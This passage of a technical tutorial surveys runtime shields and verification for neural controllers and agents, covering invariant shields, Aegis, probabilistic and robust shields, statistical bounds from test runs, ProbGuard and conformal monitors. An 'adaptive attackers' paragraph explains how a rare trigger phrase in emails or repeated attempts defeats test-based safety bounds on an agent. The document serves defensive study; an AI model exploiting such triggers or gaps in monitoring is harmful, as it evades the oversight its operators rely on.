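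2. **Prove an invariant.** An invariant is a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside, as long as the program is in control. A solver looks for a polynomial E that is at most zero on such a set and meets the three conditions below.
3. **Cover the remaining starting states.** If the proof fails, the method halves the size of the region of starting states around a sampled point and tries again. Once it succeeds, it looks for a starting state outside the invariant and synthesizes another program for it. The final program chooses among these smaller programs according to the invariant that contains the current state.
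4. **Switch during the run.** Before executing the network's action, the shield predicts the next state. If that state is inside the invariant, the network's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the shield executes the program's action.

The conditions on E are:

```
E(s) > 0        for every unsafe state s
E(s) ≤ 0        for every starting state s
E(s′) ≤ E(s)    for every step from s to s′ under the program
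```

Under the program, E starts at or below zero and never increases, so the system cannot reach an unsafe state, where E is positive. The shield extends this guarantee to the network by allowing the network's action only if it keeps the system inside the invariant, and otherwise using the program's action, which always does. This is the same induction as for the winning region, with the program supplying the safe action that must always exist.

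The invariant is usually smaller than the winning region, so the shield no longer guarantees minimal interference. A predicted state outside the invariant might be harmless, and Zhu and colleagues note only that they have no proof it is safe. Shield designers call a shield permissive if it rarely overrides safe actions.

The paper's example of the third step is the Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system with two variables, x and y. The first program, 0.39x − 1.41y, had an invariant that did not include the starting state x = 2.249, y = 2. A second program, 0.88x − 2.34y, covered the remaining starting states, so the two together are safe from every starting state, though neither is on its own. The search is not guaranteed to terminate, because the starting region can keep shrinking.

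Imitating a trained network can produce a program when training the program directly fails. Zhu and colleagues tried both approaches on a pendulum with a strict limit on the control force. Neither reinforcement learning nor random search found a suitable linear program, but imitating a trained network quickly produced one.

The proof applies to equations that only approximate the physical system. Zhu and colleagues calculate each next state by treating the current rate of change as constant for 0.01 seconds, and they acknowledge that this can be inaccurate for strongly nonlinear systems. They allow for disturbances such as a curve in the road, but assume that they can estimate tight limits on them by fitting a normal distribution. A normal distribution has no limits, so a disturbance can exceed any limit derived from it. If the pendulum is heavier than in the equations, the shield can fail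 for the same reason as the tank's shield with the strong pump.

### How often the program takes over

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 control systems, each in 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps. In seven systems, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. In the other eight, the shield prevented every failure, but the number of interventions varied widely. The table lists five of these eight. Its last two columns show the average number of steps the system needed to reach a steady state.

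| System | Failures without the shield | Interventions | Added running time | Steps, network with shield | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.41% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum, 23-degree limit | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

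As the last two columns show, the verified program alone was slower on every system and needed almost three times as many steps on the cart. This is a reason to keep the unverified network even when a verified program is available.

A shield can intervene often without being too cautious. In the platoon, the network often proposed another unsafe action immediately after a correction, and every intervention occurred in a state that was actually unsafe. For the oscillator, Zhu and colleagues found that 74% of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision. The remaining 26%, about 24,000, were unnecessary.

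The paper says the shield typically adds a few percent to running time, but it added more than 5% for eight of the 15 systems tested. The added time depends partly on the degree of the polynomial E. A higher-degree polynomial can describe a larger invariant, which reduces interventions, but it takes longer to evaluate. For a simulated car, raising the degree from 4 to 8 reduced interventions only from 128,851 to 123,671, while the added running time rose from 6.97% to 26.85%. Degree 2 was too low to find any invariant for the car within the two-hour limit. For the platoon, degree 2 worked and degree 8 exceeded the limit.

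Separating the shield from the network is useful when the requirements change. Zhu and colleagues tightened the pendulum's limit from 90 degrees to 30 and synthesized a new shield for the same network. The unshielded pendulum entered the forbidden region 41 times in 1,000 runs. There were no violations with the new shield, which overrode only 414 of 5 million decisions.

In a separate test with larger networks, the pendulum was 0.3 kilograms heavier than before. Synthesizing a new shield took 581 seconds, compared with at least 1,500 seconds to train one of these networks. Synthesizing a new shield works only if someone notices that the mass has changed and updates the equations.

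### A lighter shield with a weaker guarantee

A polynomial of degree 4 can be too slow or too large for a small drone. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, replace it with a simple comparison. Their system, Aegis, calculates a command with a linear policy and executes it only if the network's command differs from it by more than a threshold. For a quadcopter with two state variables, η and ω, the whole shield is:

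```
k = −0.48η − 1.29ω
if |network's command − k| > 0.59:  execute k
otherwise:                          execute the network's command
```

Aegis first estimates a linear model of the system by making small changes to its inputs and measuring the effects. It then derives a linear policy with a standard method from control theory and calculates the starting states from which this policy keeps the modelled system safe forever. If these don't include every required starting state, it adjusts the policy and tries again. Finally, it chooses the threshold by running simulations with different values, looking for one that gives no violations and few unnecessary interventions.

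Shi and colleagues compared Aegis with the polynomial shields of Zhu and colleagues on eight control systems. Without a shield, the networks violated the safety rule in 79 of 1,000 runs on average.

| Average over eight systems | Polynomial shields | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in 1,000 runs | 0 | 0 |
| Interventions | 473 | 313 |
| Added running time | 2.76 s | 1.28 s |
| Added memory | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |
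| Time to synthesize the shield | 337 s | 112 s |

Shi and colleagues also give 384 as the average number of interventions for Aegis, but their results for the individual systems average 313. Almost two thirds of the overall reduction came from one of the two cart systems. For the platoon of four cars, interventions fell only from 18 to 17.

The savings in time and memory are convincing, but the shield made the networks slower to reach a steady state. The networks took 13.3 steps on average alone and 23.6 with Aegis, close to the 25.1 that the linear policies took alone, so the shield removed most of the advantage of using a network. Counting interventions isn't enough to judge how much a shield affects performance, because a few interventions can have a large effect on the rest of a run.

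Shi and colleagues prove safety only for the linear policy acting alone, though they write that Aegis ensures safety at all times. The proof does not cover the network's commands that stay within the threshold, and many small deviations can add up.

For example, suppose a system has one variable x, which must stay between −1 and 1. Each step adds the command to x, and the linear policy's command is −0.5x. This policy halves x at every step, so it is safe from every permitted starting state. Now let the threshold be 0.6, and let the network's command always exceed the linear policy's by exactly 0.6. Starting from 0, x becomes 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05, which is outside the safe range, and the shield never intervenes.

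With a threshold of 0.4, the same system is provably safe. If x is between −0.8 and 0.8, half of x plus a deviation of at most 0.4 is also in that range. A developer could prove the same kind of result for an Aegis shield by treating the threshold as the largest possible disturbance to the linear policy. In Aegis, the threshold is instead chosen from simulations, so the absence of violations is a test result rather than a proof.

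In an experiment by Shi and colleagues, the system averaged 117 violations in 1,000 runs when the shield used random thresholds, compared with 79 without a shield. A linear policy that is safe by itself can therefore make the system less safe if a bad switching rule combines it with a neural network.

Aegis also requires the safe states to form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Limits on speed or angle usually meet this condition, but a rule against a robot hitting a pillar in the middle of a room does not, because the straight line between two safe positions can pass through the pillar.

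### Later extensions and the remaining work

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* summarises several extensions of shields. Some shields work when the agent can observe only part of the state. Others cover systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching, or accept rules about quantities with infinitely many possible values. For groups of agents, researchers have divided one large synthesis problem into smaller ones, each with assumptions about the other agents. One project replaced the fixed backup action with a planner that accounts for both safety and progress on the task. Another verified the network first and activated the shield only in regions where the network was unsafe, which could reduce runtime overhead. Other shields limit the probability of a violation instead of excluding it.

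Larger systems remain difficult to shield. Shi and colleagues mention a method by Xiong et al. for systems with hundreds of dimensions, and another that uses a predictive controller as the backup. They left both out of their comparison because the methods still let some unsafe commands through.

Pranger and Könighofer attribute the limited use of shields in reinforcement learning to the effort of connecting the tools and building the model. Their library, TempestPy, handles most of the connection through a standard programming interface. It generates models automatically for a collection of grid worlds, but users have to write the model for any other environment.

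The user must also supply the labelling function, which here translates each observation into a state of the model. Suppose the small tank holds 4.6 units with the valve open, and the function rounds this down to (4, open). The shield treats the state as safe and closes the valve, but the level can still rise by 2 to 6.6, which is above the limit. To avoid this, the model has to treat "level 4" as any level from 4 up to 5, and synthesis then removes (4, open) from the winning region.

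## Stating a guarantee as a probability

The shields described so far enforce a ban, which requires a winning region. The small tank with the stronger pump had none, so an engineer who cannot change the hardware may have to accept a limit instead, such as "the tank overflows in at most 1% of runs".

A limit on the probability of an overflow is harder to enforce than a ban on overflows. A single overflow violates the ban, so a shield can enforce it by preventing overflows in every run. No single run can violate a 1% limit, because the limit applies to all the ways the run could have gone, weighted by their probabilities, and the shield has information about only one of them.

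The environment model also has to give the probability of each next state for every state and action, which makes it a Markov decision process (MDP).

### Limiting the risk of each step

A shield can limit how much risk each action adds without guaranteeing any limit on the overall probability of failure. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show this with a three-state example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. Their example uses a δ-shield, which calculates the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from the current state and blocks any action that raises it by more than a chosen factor.

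Their example can be retold with a robot that passes two junctions and then a final stretch, where it crashes with 10% probability whatever it does. At each junction, it can take a detour, which adds no risk, or a shortcut, on which it crashes with 10% probability. The limit on the probability of a crash over the whole route is 20%.

| Route | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| two detours | 10% |
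| one detour, one shortcut | 19% |
| two shortcuts | 27.1% |

At either junction, a shortcut raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%, a factor of 1.9. A δ-shield that allows the risk to double therefore permits both shortcuts, and a robot that takes both has a total risk above the limit. Checking the remaining risk against 20% at each junction fails too, because a robot that has survived the first shortcut faces a risk of only 19% if it takes the second. With ten junctions in a row, the δ-shield would permit ten shortcuts and a crash probability of 69%.

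The factor causes a different problem when some policy can avoid failure entirely. The lowest possible risk is then zero, and any multiple of zero is zero, so the δ-shield blocks every action that carries any risk. An additive version, which limits the increase in risk to a set number of percentage points, avoids this problem but still gives no overall guarantee.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

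Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shield enforcing a ban can be safe without interfering with any safe policy. Heck and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general for any probability limit strictly between 0% and 100%.

The proof needs one random event and two choices. Suppose a gate sends a robot left or right with equal probability. On either side the robot can stop, which is safe, or drive on, which always ends in a crash. The probability of a crash must be at most 50%.

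| Policy | On the left | On the right | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | drive | stop | 50% |
| B | stop | drive | 50% |
| C | drive | drive | 100% |

Assume some shield keeps every policy within the limit and never changes policies A and B, which are both within it. Suppose policy C runs under this shield, the gate sends the robot left, and the robot proposes to drive.

- If the shield changes this choice, it also changes policy A's choice, because A has behaved in exactly the same way up to this point.
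- If the shield permits the choice, it must interfere with driving on the right to keep policy C within the limit. It then also interferes with policy B.

Either way, the assumption fails. Policies A and C differ only in what they would have done on the right, so a shield that receives only the choices made in the current run cannot distinguish them.

The same argument works for a 1% limit if a random step comes first. In this step, the robot crashes immediately with probability 0.5%, reaches the gate with probability 1%, and otherwise finishes safely. The total risk is at most 1% exactly when the risk at the gate is at most 50%.

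### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A designer has to give up some safety or some permissiveness. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the policy would have made the safest choices on every path the run did not take. It keeps a running total of the extra risk:

```
incurred risk = sum over the choices so far of
    (probability of reaching the choice)
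    × (lowest achievable risk after it − lowest achievable risk before it)
```

The shield permits a choice as long as the total added risk stays within an allowance, which is the limit minus the lowest achievable risk at the start. On the robot's route, the allowance is 10 percentage points. The first shortcut adds 9. The second would add another 8.1, because the robot reaches it with a probability of 90%. That would bring the total to 17.1, so the shield blocks the second shortcut.

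The optimistic shield fails at the gate. Driving on the left and driving on the right each use 50 points, which is exactly the allowance, so the shield permits both, and policy C always crashes. The shield guarantees only that it never changes a safe policy and that the choices it has let through in any one run are compatible with some safe policy.

A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous choices on all the other paths. It permits a risky action only after the policy's safer choices have lowered the risk enough to make room for it. On the route, the worst-case risk is 27.1%, so the policy must first lower it by 7.1 points. A detour at the first junction lowers it by 8.1 points, after which the shield permits the second shortcut. At the gate, the shield never permits driving. This shield keeps every policy within the limit, but it blocks policies A and B.

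A saturated shield lies between these. It is safe, but permitting any further policy would make it unsafe. One saturated shield for the gate permits driving only on the left, and another permits it only on the right. A third lets the policy drive on the left with a probability of up to 30% and on the right with a probability of up to 70%. All three satisfy the 50% limit, so someone has to decide which behaviour to permit within it.

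Heck and colleagues use the policy's own logs to choose which actions the shield permits. Their algorithm starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions. It adds each logged choice, with its history, to the permitted set and recalculates the worst-case risk of any policy the enlarged shield would permit. It keeps the addition only if this risk is within the limit. The order matters because useless risky choices early in the log can use up the allowed risk.

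An online version starts without logs and updates the shield after each run. Updating it during a run would break the guarantee, because the algorithm would permit driving on whichever side that run takes, which would let policy C through again.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery maps. They used three agents and three limits in each, for 36 combinations. The table shows some results for the agent that ignored safety. "Allowed" is the share of its choices that the shield left unchanged. The classical shield, which permits only the safest actions, kept the failure probability at zero throughout.

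| Environment and limit | Failures, no shield | Allowed, classical | Failures, additive δ-shield | Allowed, additive δ-shield | Failures, shield from logs | Allowed, shield from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 77.1% | 47.9% | 100% | 5.0% | 84.8% |
| Smaller drone map, 20% | 24.0% | 20.7% | 24.0% | 100% | 20.0% | 65.6% |
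| Larger drone map, 20% | 91.2% | 16.0% | 13.9% | 91.5% | 20.0% | 74.3% |

The additive δ-shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations and often behaved like the classical shield or like no shield. But on the larger drone map it stayed within the limit and was less restrictive than the shield from logs, so a local rule can work well through luck or careful tuning.

The shields built from logs never exceeded the limit, but they needed a lot of data. In most cases, they came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 construction steps. For an agent that acted at random on the smaller drone map, they allowed 72.2% of choices, no more than the classical shield. A random agent rarely repeats a history, so its logs probably contained little that applied to new runs. A simpler shield that ignores history allowed 81.2% for the same agent and map at the 20% limit.

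The shield also needs the environment's exact transition probabilities and, if the policy is stochastic, the policy's probability for each action. Companies that sell access to closed language models may not provide these action probabilities.

### Learning the environment's probabilities from data

Developers rarely know the exact probabilities. If they estimate them from data and treat the estimates as exact, sampling errors can make the shield too permissive. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with an interval. The shield must keep the risk within the limit even if an adversary picks the worst probabilities from the intervals at every step.

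The resulting guarantee contains two probabilities that a reader can easily confuse:

- The violation limit concerns runs. For example, the policy breaks the rule in at most 1% of them.
- The confidence concerns the data. For example, with a probability of at least 95%, the sampling produced intervals that contain all the true probabilities.

The 1% limit is guaranteed for every policy that obeys the shield, but only if the intervals contain the true probabilities. Running the system more often does not average out the 5% chance that the intervals are wrong, because every run uses the same shield and the same intervals. Reporting the result as "94% safe" or "99% safe" would hide the difference between this 5% chance and the 1% limit.

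The intervals come from the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate a range for an unknown probability from a count. If a tank's pump surges in 0 of 300 trials, the two-sided 95% interval for the probability of a surge runs from 0 to 1.2%. But the 95% confidence has to hold for all the transitions in the model together. With 1,000 transitions, each interval is allowed only a 0.005% chance of missing the true value, which raises the upper end to 3.5%. The adversary can use that 3.5% at every step, so a long run can look very dangerous when the data are sparse.

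A count of zero doesn't prove that a transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore require the developer to know which transitions can occur, or to assume that every possible transition has at least a minimum probability. If the assumed minimum is too high, the model could omit a rare surge.

Their shield is also permissive. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, for every policy that is safe under the worst-case probabilities, the shield allows one that earns as much reward. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because their shield requires more information from the policy. With each action, the policy must output a violation budget for every possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the worst-case probabilities, may not exceed the current budget.

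Before the gate opens, policy A declares a budget of 100% for the left and 0% for the right. The shield then permits driving on the left and would block it on the right. Policy B declares the reverse. Policy C cannot declare 100% for both sides because the average would exceed 50%. The budgets thus give the shield information about what the policy would do on the path not taken. A finished policy from a supplier doesn't declare budgets, so using this shield requires changing the policy or adding a component that chooses the budgets.

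Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman, with two variants of each. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action and set the overall confidence to 95%. Shields based on point estimates often fell below the required probability of safety at small and moderate sample sizes. The interval-based shields met the requirement whenever there was enough data to build one, but earned less reward at first. On slippery Pacman, small samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

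Each evaluation used 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. Fifteen episodes without a violation would still leave a 95% upper bound of 18% on the violation rate, so the guarantee depends on the proof rather than these tests. The samples used to learn the probability intervals came from a simulator of the same environment in which the policy then ran. If the simulator differs from the real environment, the intervals may not contain the real probabilities, however many samples are used.

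Reusing data can also undermine the stated confidence. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning a set of states from which a system can stay safe for a fixed number of steps with high probability. The proof applies to a set chosen in advance and uses independent data for each stage of the calculation. The practical version searches for the set with the same data and then updates the shield repeatedly, so the certificate no longer holds without a separate argument. A developer can reserve a fresh dataset to check the finished shield.

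### What 300 clean runs show

Many developers have no environment model, only a log of test runs without a violation. Such a log can support a statistical claim about the violation rate p. If the runs are independent and each violates the rule with probability p, the probability of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% at:

```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%
```

If 300 runs produce no violations, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one violation with a probability above 95%. The two-sided interval mentioned earlier ends at 1.2% because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on the upper side. As a rule of thumb, n clean runs give an upper bound of 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. One violation in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%.

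A bound of 1% is weak for a busy product. An agent that handles 10,000 sessions a day could break the rule 100 times a day without exceeding it. The bound also covers only the violations that the monitor detects. If the monitor detects 70% of all violations, 300 runs without an alarm give a bound of about 1.4% on the total violation rate.

Dependence between runs raises the upper bound. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 10 tasks repeated 30 times each, and whether the agent breaks the rule depends almost entirely on the task. The log then contains about 10 independent observations, and the upper bound is 26%. Shared memory between sessions has a similar effect because one session can influence the next. A developer should sample tasks independently and count tasks rather than repetitions. Restarting the count after each violation until there are 300 clean runs in a row also invalidates the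 calculation.

The test gives no guarantee for an input distribution that differs arbitrarily from the tested one. If the difference has a known limit, we can adjust the bound. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. If it is at most 5 percentage points, a 1% bound becomes 6%. A new language, a new tool or a model update can change the distribution of runs by far more.

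**Adaptive attackers.** Suppose the agent breaks the rule only when an email contains a phrase that occurs in one in 100,000 ordinary emails. A test with 300 ordinary emails will almost certainly find no violations, and the claim that the violation rate on such emails is below 1% will be true. An attacker who finds the phrase can then trigger a violation in every run. Even without such a phrase, attackers can keep trying. At a violation rate of 1% per attempt, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success.

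Testing with a fixed collection of attacks doesn't solve this, because the bound covers new attacks drawn from the same source but not attacks that someone designs after studying the defence. A strict gate avoids the problem for the rules it can enforce, since its guarantee doesn't depend on how often a prompt occurs.

### Predicting violations with a learned Markov chain

A three-valued monitor's verdict stays inconclusive until a violation is certain, which can be too late to prevent it. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a future violation while the run continues. Its example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. The longer the agent stays away, the fewer chances it has to return in time.

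ProbGuard works in four steps.

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is one symbolic state.
2. The software converts recorded runs into sequences of these states and counts the transitions. In the example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 observed steps from the state with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen, which gives a probability of 16.85%. A smoothing step gives possible but unobserved transitions a small probability.
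3. The resulting Markov chain gives the probability of staying safe from each state. Unlike an MDP, it has no separate actions, because the agent's choices are already part of the transition probabilities.
4. During a run, ProbGuard looks up the current state. If the probability of staying safe is below a threshold, such as 0.9, it intervenes.

For an agent built on the LangChain framework, the intervention can be a warning added to the prompt. The agent may ignore the warning, so it is weaker than a gate. A stricter setting halts the agent.

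The prediction relies on the Markov assumption that the future depends only on the current symbolic state. If the state leaves out how long the agent has been away, the chain gives the same risk after one minute as after nine. ProbGuard handles some deadlines by adding a countdown to the state.

The chain also describes the agent that produced the runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues call the method policy-agnostic because it needs no access to the agent's internals, but a new model or prompt can still change the transition probabilities. The chain then has to be learned again, whereas a shield's guarantee covers any policy.

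Wang, Poskitt and colleagues show that if every state is visited often enough, the estimated probability of safety is within a chosen error of the true one, with a chosen confidence. The number of visits needed grows with the square of a factor that measures how much small errors in the transitions can affect the final probability. In autonomous driving, where the state usually stays the same from one step to the next, this factor is about 10 to 100 million. They use a narrower guarantee for driving that needs fewer samples, but their experiments used only 30 runs per scenario. That is far too few to formally certify a statistical guarantee, so the results only measure usefulness.

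In seven driving scenarios on the Apollo simulator, ProbGuard warned before every violation. The average warning time depended heavily on the threshold.

| Scenario | Warning at threshold 0.3 | Warning at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| 2: red light | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| 3: collision | 0.34 s | 23.87 s |
| 4: red light | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| 5: red light | 6.22 s | 21.06 s |
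| 6: collision | 12.57 s | 38.66 s |
| 7: traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues highlight warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, at a threshold without false alarms. At a threshold of 0.3, however, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The stricter threshold gives more time, but a detection rate of 100% is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Apollo uses neural networks and handwritten rules rather than a language model.

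The household tests used a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Warnings in the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and retained 80.4% of the task completion achieved without monitoring. Halting reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings.

### Conformal prediction for temporal-logic monitors

Conformal prediction can turn any predictor's past errors into a statistical guarantee without a Markov assumption. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) applies it to signal temporal logic (STL), a temporal logic for numerical signals. STL formulas have a margin as well as a truth value. For the rule that the tank's level stays below 100 litres for the next minute, the margin is 100 minus the highest level in that minute. A positive margin means the run keeps the rule.

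Suppose a neural network predicts the level for the next minute. The developer records K further runs that the network was not trained on and measures how much it overestimated the margin in each:

```
error = predicted margin − actual margin
C     = the p-th smallest error, where p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉
```

Here δ is the permitted failure probability. With 199 calibration runs and δ = 5%, C is the 190th smallest error. If a new run comes from the same distribution and is independent of the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200, so it is at most C with probability at least 95%. If C is 3 litres and the network predicts a peak of 95 litres, the predicted margin of 5 litres exceeds C and the monitor reports that the run will stay safe. At a predicted peak of 98 litres, the margin is only 2 litres, so the monitor does not report that the run will stay safe.

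The network can be arbitrarily bad. C then becomes large and the monitor rarely reports "safe", but the 95% statement remains true.

That statement guarantees that at most 5% of all runs receive the verdict "safe" and then break the rule. The violation rate among runs with that verdict can be higher. If only 10% of runs receive it, up to half of those could break the rule. The 5% limit also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration runs, so an unlucky set can give a higher error rate for as long as the developer uses it.

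This direct method doesn't show which part of a complicated rule is at risk. Lindemann and colleagues offer an indirect method, which calculates a range for the state at every future step and takes the worst margin within those ranges. It is easier to interpret, but it needs more data because it divides δ among the steps. With δ = 5%, the direct method needs at least 19 calibration runs, while the indirect method with 200 steps needs at least 3,999.

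Lindemann and colleagues tested both methods in an F-16 simulator, where the aircraft had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They used 5,680 calibration runs and 100 test runs. The direct method's error stayed within C in 96 of the test runs, and neither method reported "safe" for a run that broke the rule. In a driving simulator, they had only 200 calibration runs per controller and tested only the direct method. One rule limited the car's distance from the centre of the lane. Under one controller, one of 100 runs was reported "safe" and then broke this rule, and under the other, none did.

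These tests checked each run at one fixed time. A monitor that repeats the check every second has many chances to be wrong in the same run, so a 95% guarantee for each check is not a 95% guarantee for the whole run. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) therefore reports separate results for calibration at random times and over whole episodes.

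Later work mainly addresses the assumption that calibration and deployment runs come from the same distribution. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, assume a known upper bound on the distance between the two distributions and make the monitor more cautious to match. For example, if the total variation distance is at most 3 percentage points, calibrating at δ = 2% gives a 5% limit in deployment. If the distance may be 5 points or more, no calibration can preserve the 5% limit. They tested the method on simulated drone swarms and treat a drone that deliberately departs from the plan as one source of the difference between the distributions. They acknowledge that the distance is often not known exactly, so the developer has to choose a value.

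*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns STL rules from data and uses a small set of deployment runs to estimate how much more or less likely each kind of run is in deployment than in training. It then gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble deployment. The guarantee therefore also depends on the accuracy of these weights, and a new kind of attack may not appear in the deployment data until someone has used it.

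## Proving a property for all inputs, and checking the proof's assumptions at run time

Unlike a statistical bound, an offline proof covers an input that an attacker designs after the test, provided the input lies in the set for which the developer proved the property. The proof covers such an input because it makes no assumption about how likely each input is.

A proof about a neural network needs the network's exact weights, a set of inputs and a property of the outputs. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem as a search for a counterexample:

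```
Given a network N, an input condition P and an unwanted output condition Q,
is there an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold?
```

If no input satisfies P while the network's output satisfies Q, the network behaves as required on every input that satisfies P. For the water tank, P could be "the level is between 94 and 100 litres and the valve has been closed for at least three seconds", and Q could be "the network opens the valve". Deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete, and the running time of known methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

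### A network small enough to check by hand

Many verification tools handle networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The following network has two of them, and both of its inputs lie between 0 and 1:

```
y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)
```

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. This is true because y is the distance between x1 and x2, which is at most 1. The simplest automatic method calculates a range for each unit. Since x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges gives a bound of 2, which is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The calculation ignores that the two units can never both be positive. Splitting the inputs at x1 = x2 takes this into account.

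| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 2 |
| x1 ≥ x2 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 ≤ x2 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 |

The two halves cover all inputs, so the claim is proved. Verification tools automate the same procedure. β-CROWN, one of the methods surveyed in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), combines calculated bounds with a search that splits the problem into cases. Verification is slow because there can be so many cases. A network with 128 ReLUs has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of active and inactive units, so a tool can finish only if its bounds rule out large groups of combinations at once.

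A tool can also split the input ranges without using information about the units. Halving both ranges gives four squares, and the simple bounds then give y ≤ 1 on each. With 20 inputs, halving every range would give about a million boxes.

Random sampling can't replace this proof. A second network that adds 1000 × ReLU(x1 − 0.999) to y gives the same outputs as the first unless x1 exceeds 0.999, but at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 it outputs 2. It breaks the claim on about one input in 8,000, so a test with 1,000 random inputs has an 88% chance of missing the error. A larger test would still miss a spike that was narrow and steep enough.

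Samples can help prove a property for all inputs if there is also a limit on how fast the output can change. In the first network, moving each input by at most 0.25 changes y by at most 0.5. Every possible input is within 0.25 on each axis of one of nine grid points, whose coordinates are 0, 0.5 or 1. Since y is at most 1 at all nine points, it is at most 1.5 everywhere. The second network's output can change about a thousand times faster, so the same argument would need a much finer grid.

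Trained policies can have such hidden failures too. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 policies for each of two navigation tasks and examined the five best for the simpler task, Particle World. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, yet for each one, verification found inputs on which it acts unsafely. None of the hundreds of policies they analysed was safe on the whole input set. In another measurement, the same five policies had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. A policy that collides in 0.3% of trials has about a three-in-four chance of completing 100 trials without a collision.

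### From one output to a closed loop

In a closed loop, the network's action changes the system's state, which determines the network's next input. A proof about the loop therefore also needs a model of the environment.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the connection with a deliberately simple car. Its position p must stay above zero, and its controller chooses a velocity v at least once every T seconds. The safety argument has two parts:

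```
about the model:     if p > 0 at the start and every chosen v satisfies p + T·v > 0,
                     then p > 0 at all later times
about the network:   for every p > 0, the network's output v satisfies p + T·v > 0
```

The first part holds because at most T seconds pass before the next decision. During that time, the position never falls below the smaller of p and p + T·v, and both are positive. So p > 0 is an invariant, and the same argument applies to every later decision. The second part is a question about single outputs, like the one about the two-input network. Together, the two parts prove that this network keeps the car safe for a trip of any length.

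Reachability analysis starts with all possible initial states and, without needing an invariant, calculates for each step a set that contains every state the system could be in. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps calculated. The sets are often too large, for the same reason as the bound of 2 on the small network. In the earlier one-variable system, x starts between −1 and 1 and the controller halves it at each step by adding −0.5x. If the analysis treats x and the controller's command as independent, the calculated range is −1.5 to 1.5 after one step and −2.25 to 2.25 after two. More refined methods track how the quantities depend on each other, but errors can still accumulate over a long run.

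For this system, "x is between −1 and 1" is an obvious invariant. The difficulty lies in finding an invariant for a complicated system. A barrier certificate describes one with a function B that is non-negative inside the invariant and negative outside. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give three conditions for it:

```
B(x) ≥ 0                                for every initial state x
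B(x) < 0                                for every unsafe state x
(rate of change of B at x) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0    for every x with B(x) ≥ 0
```

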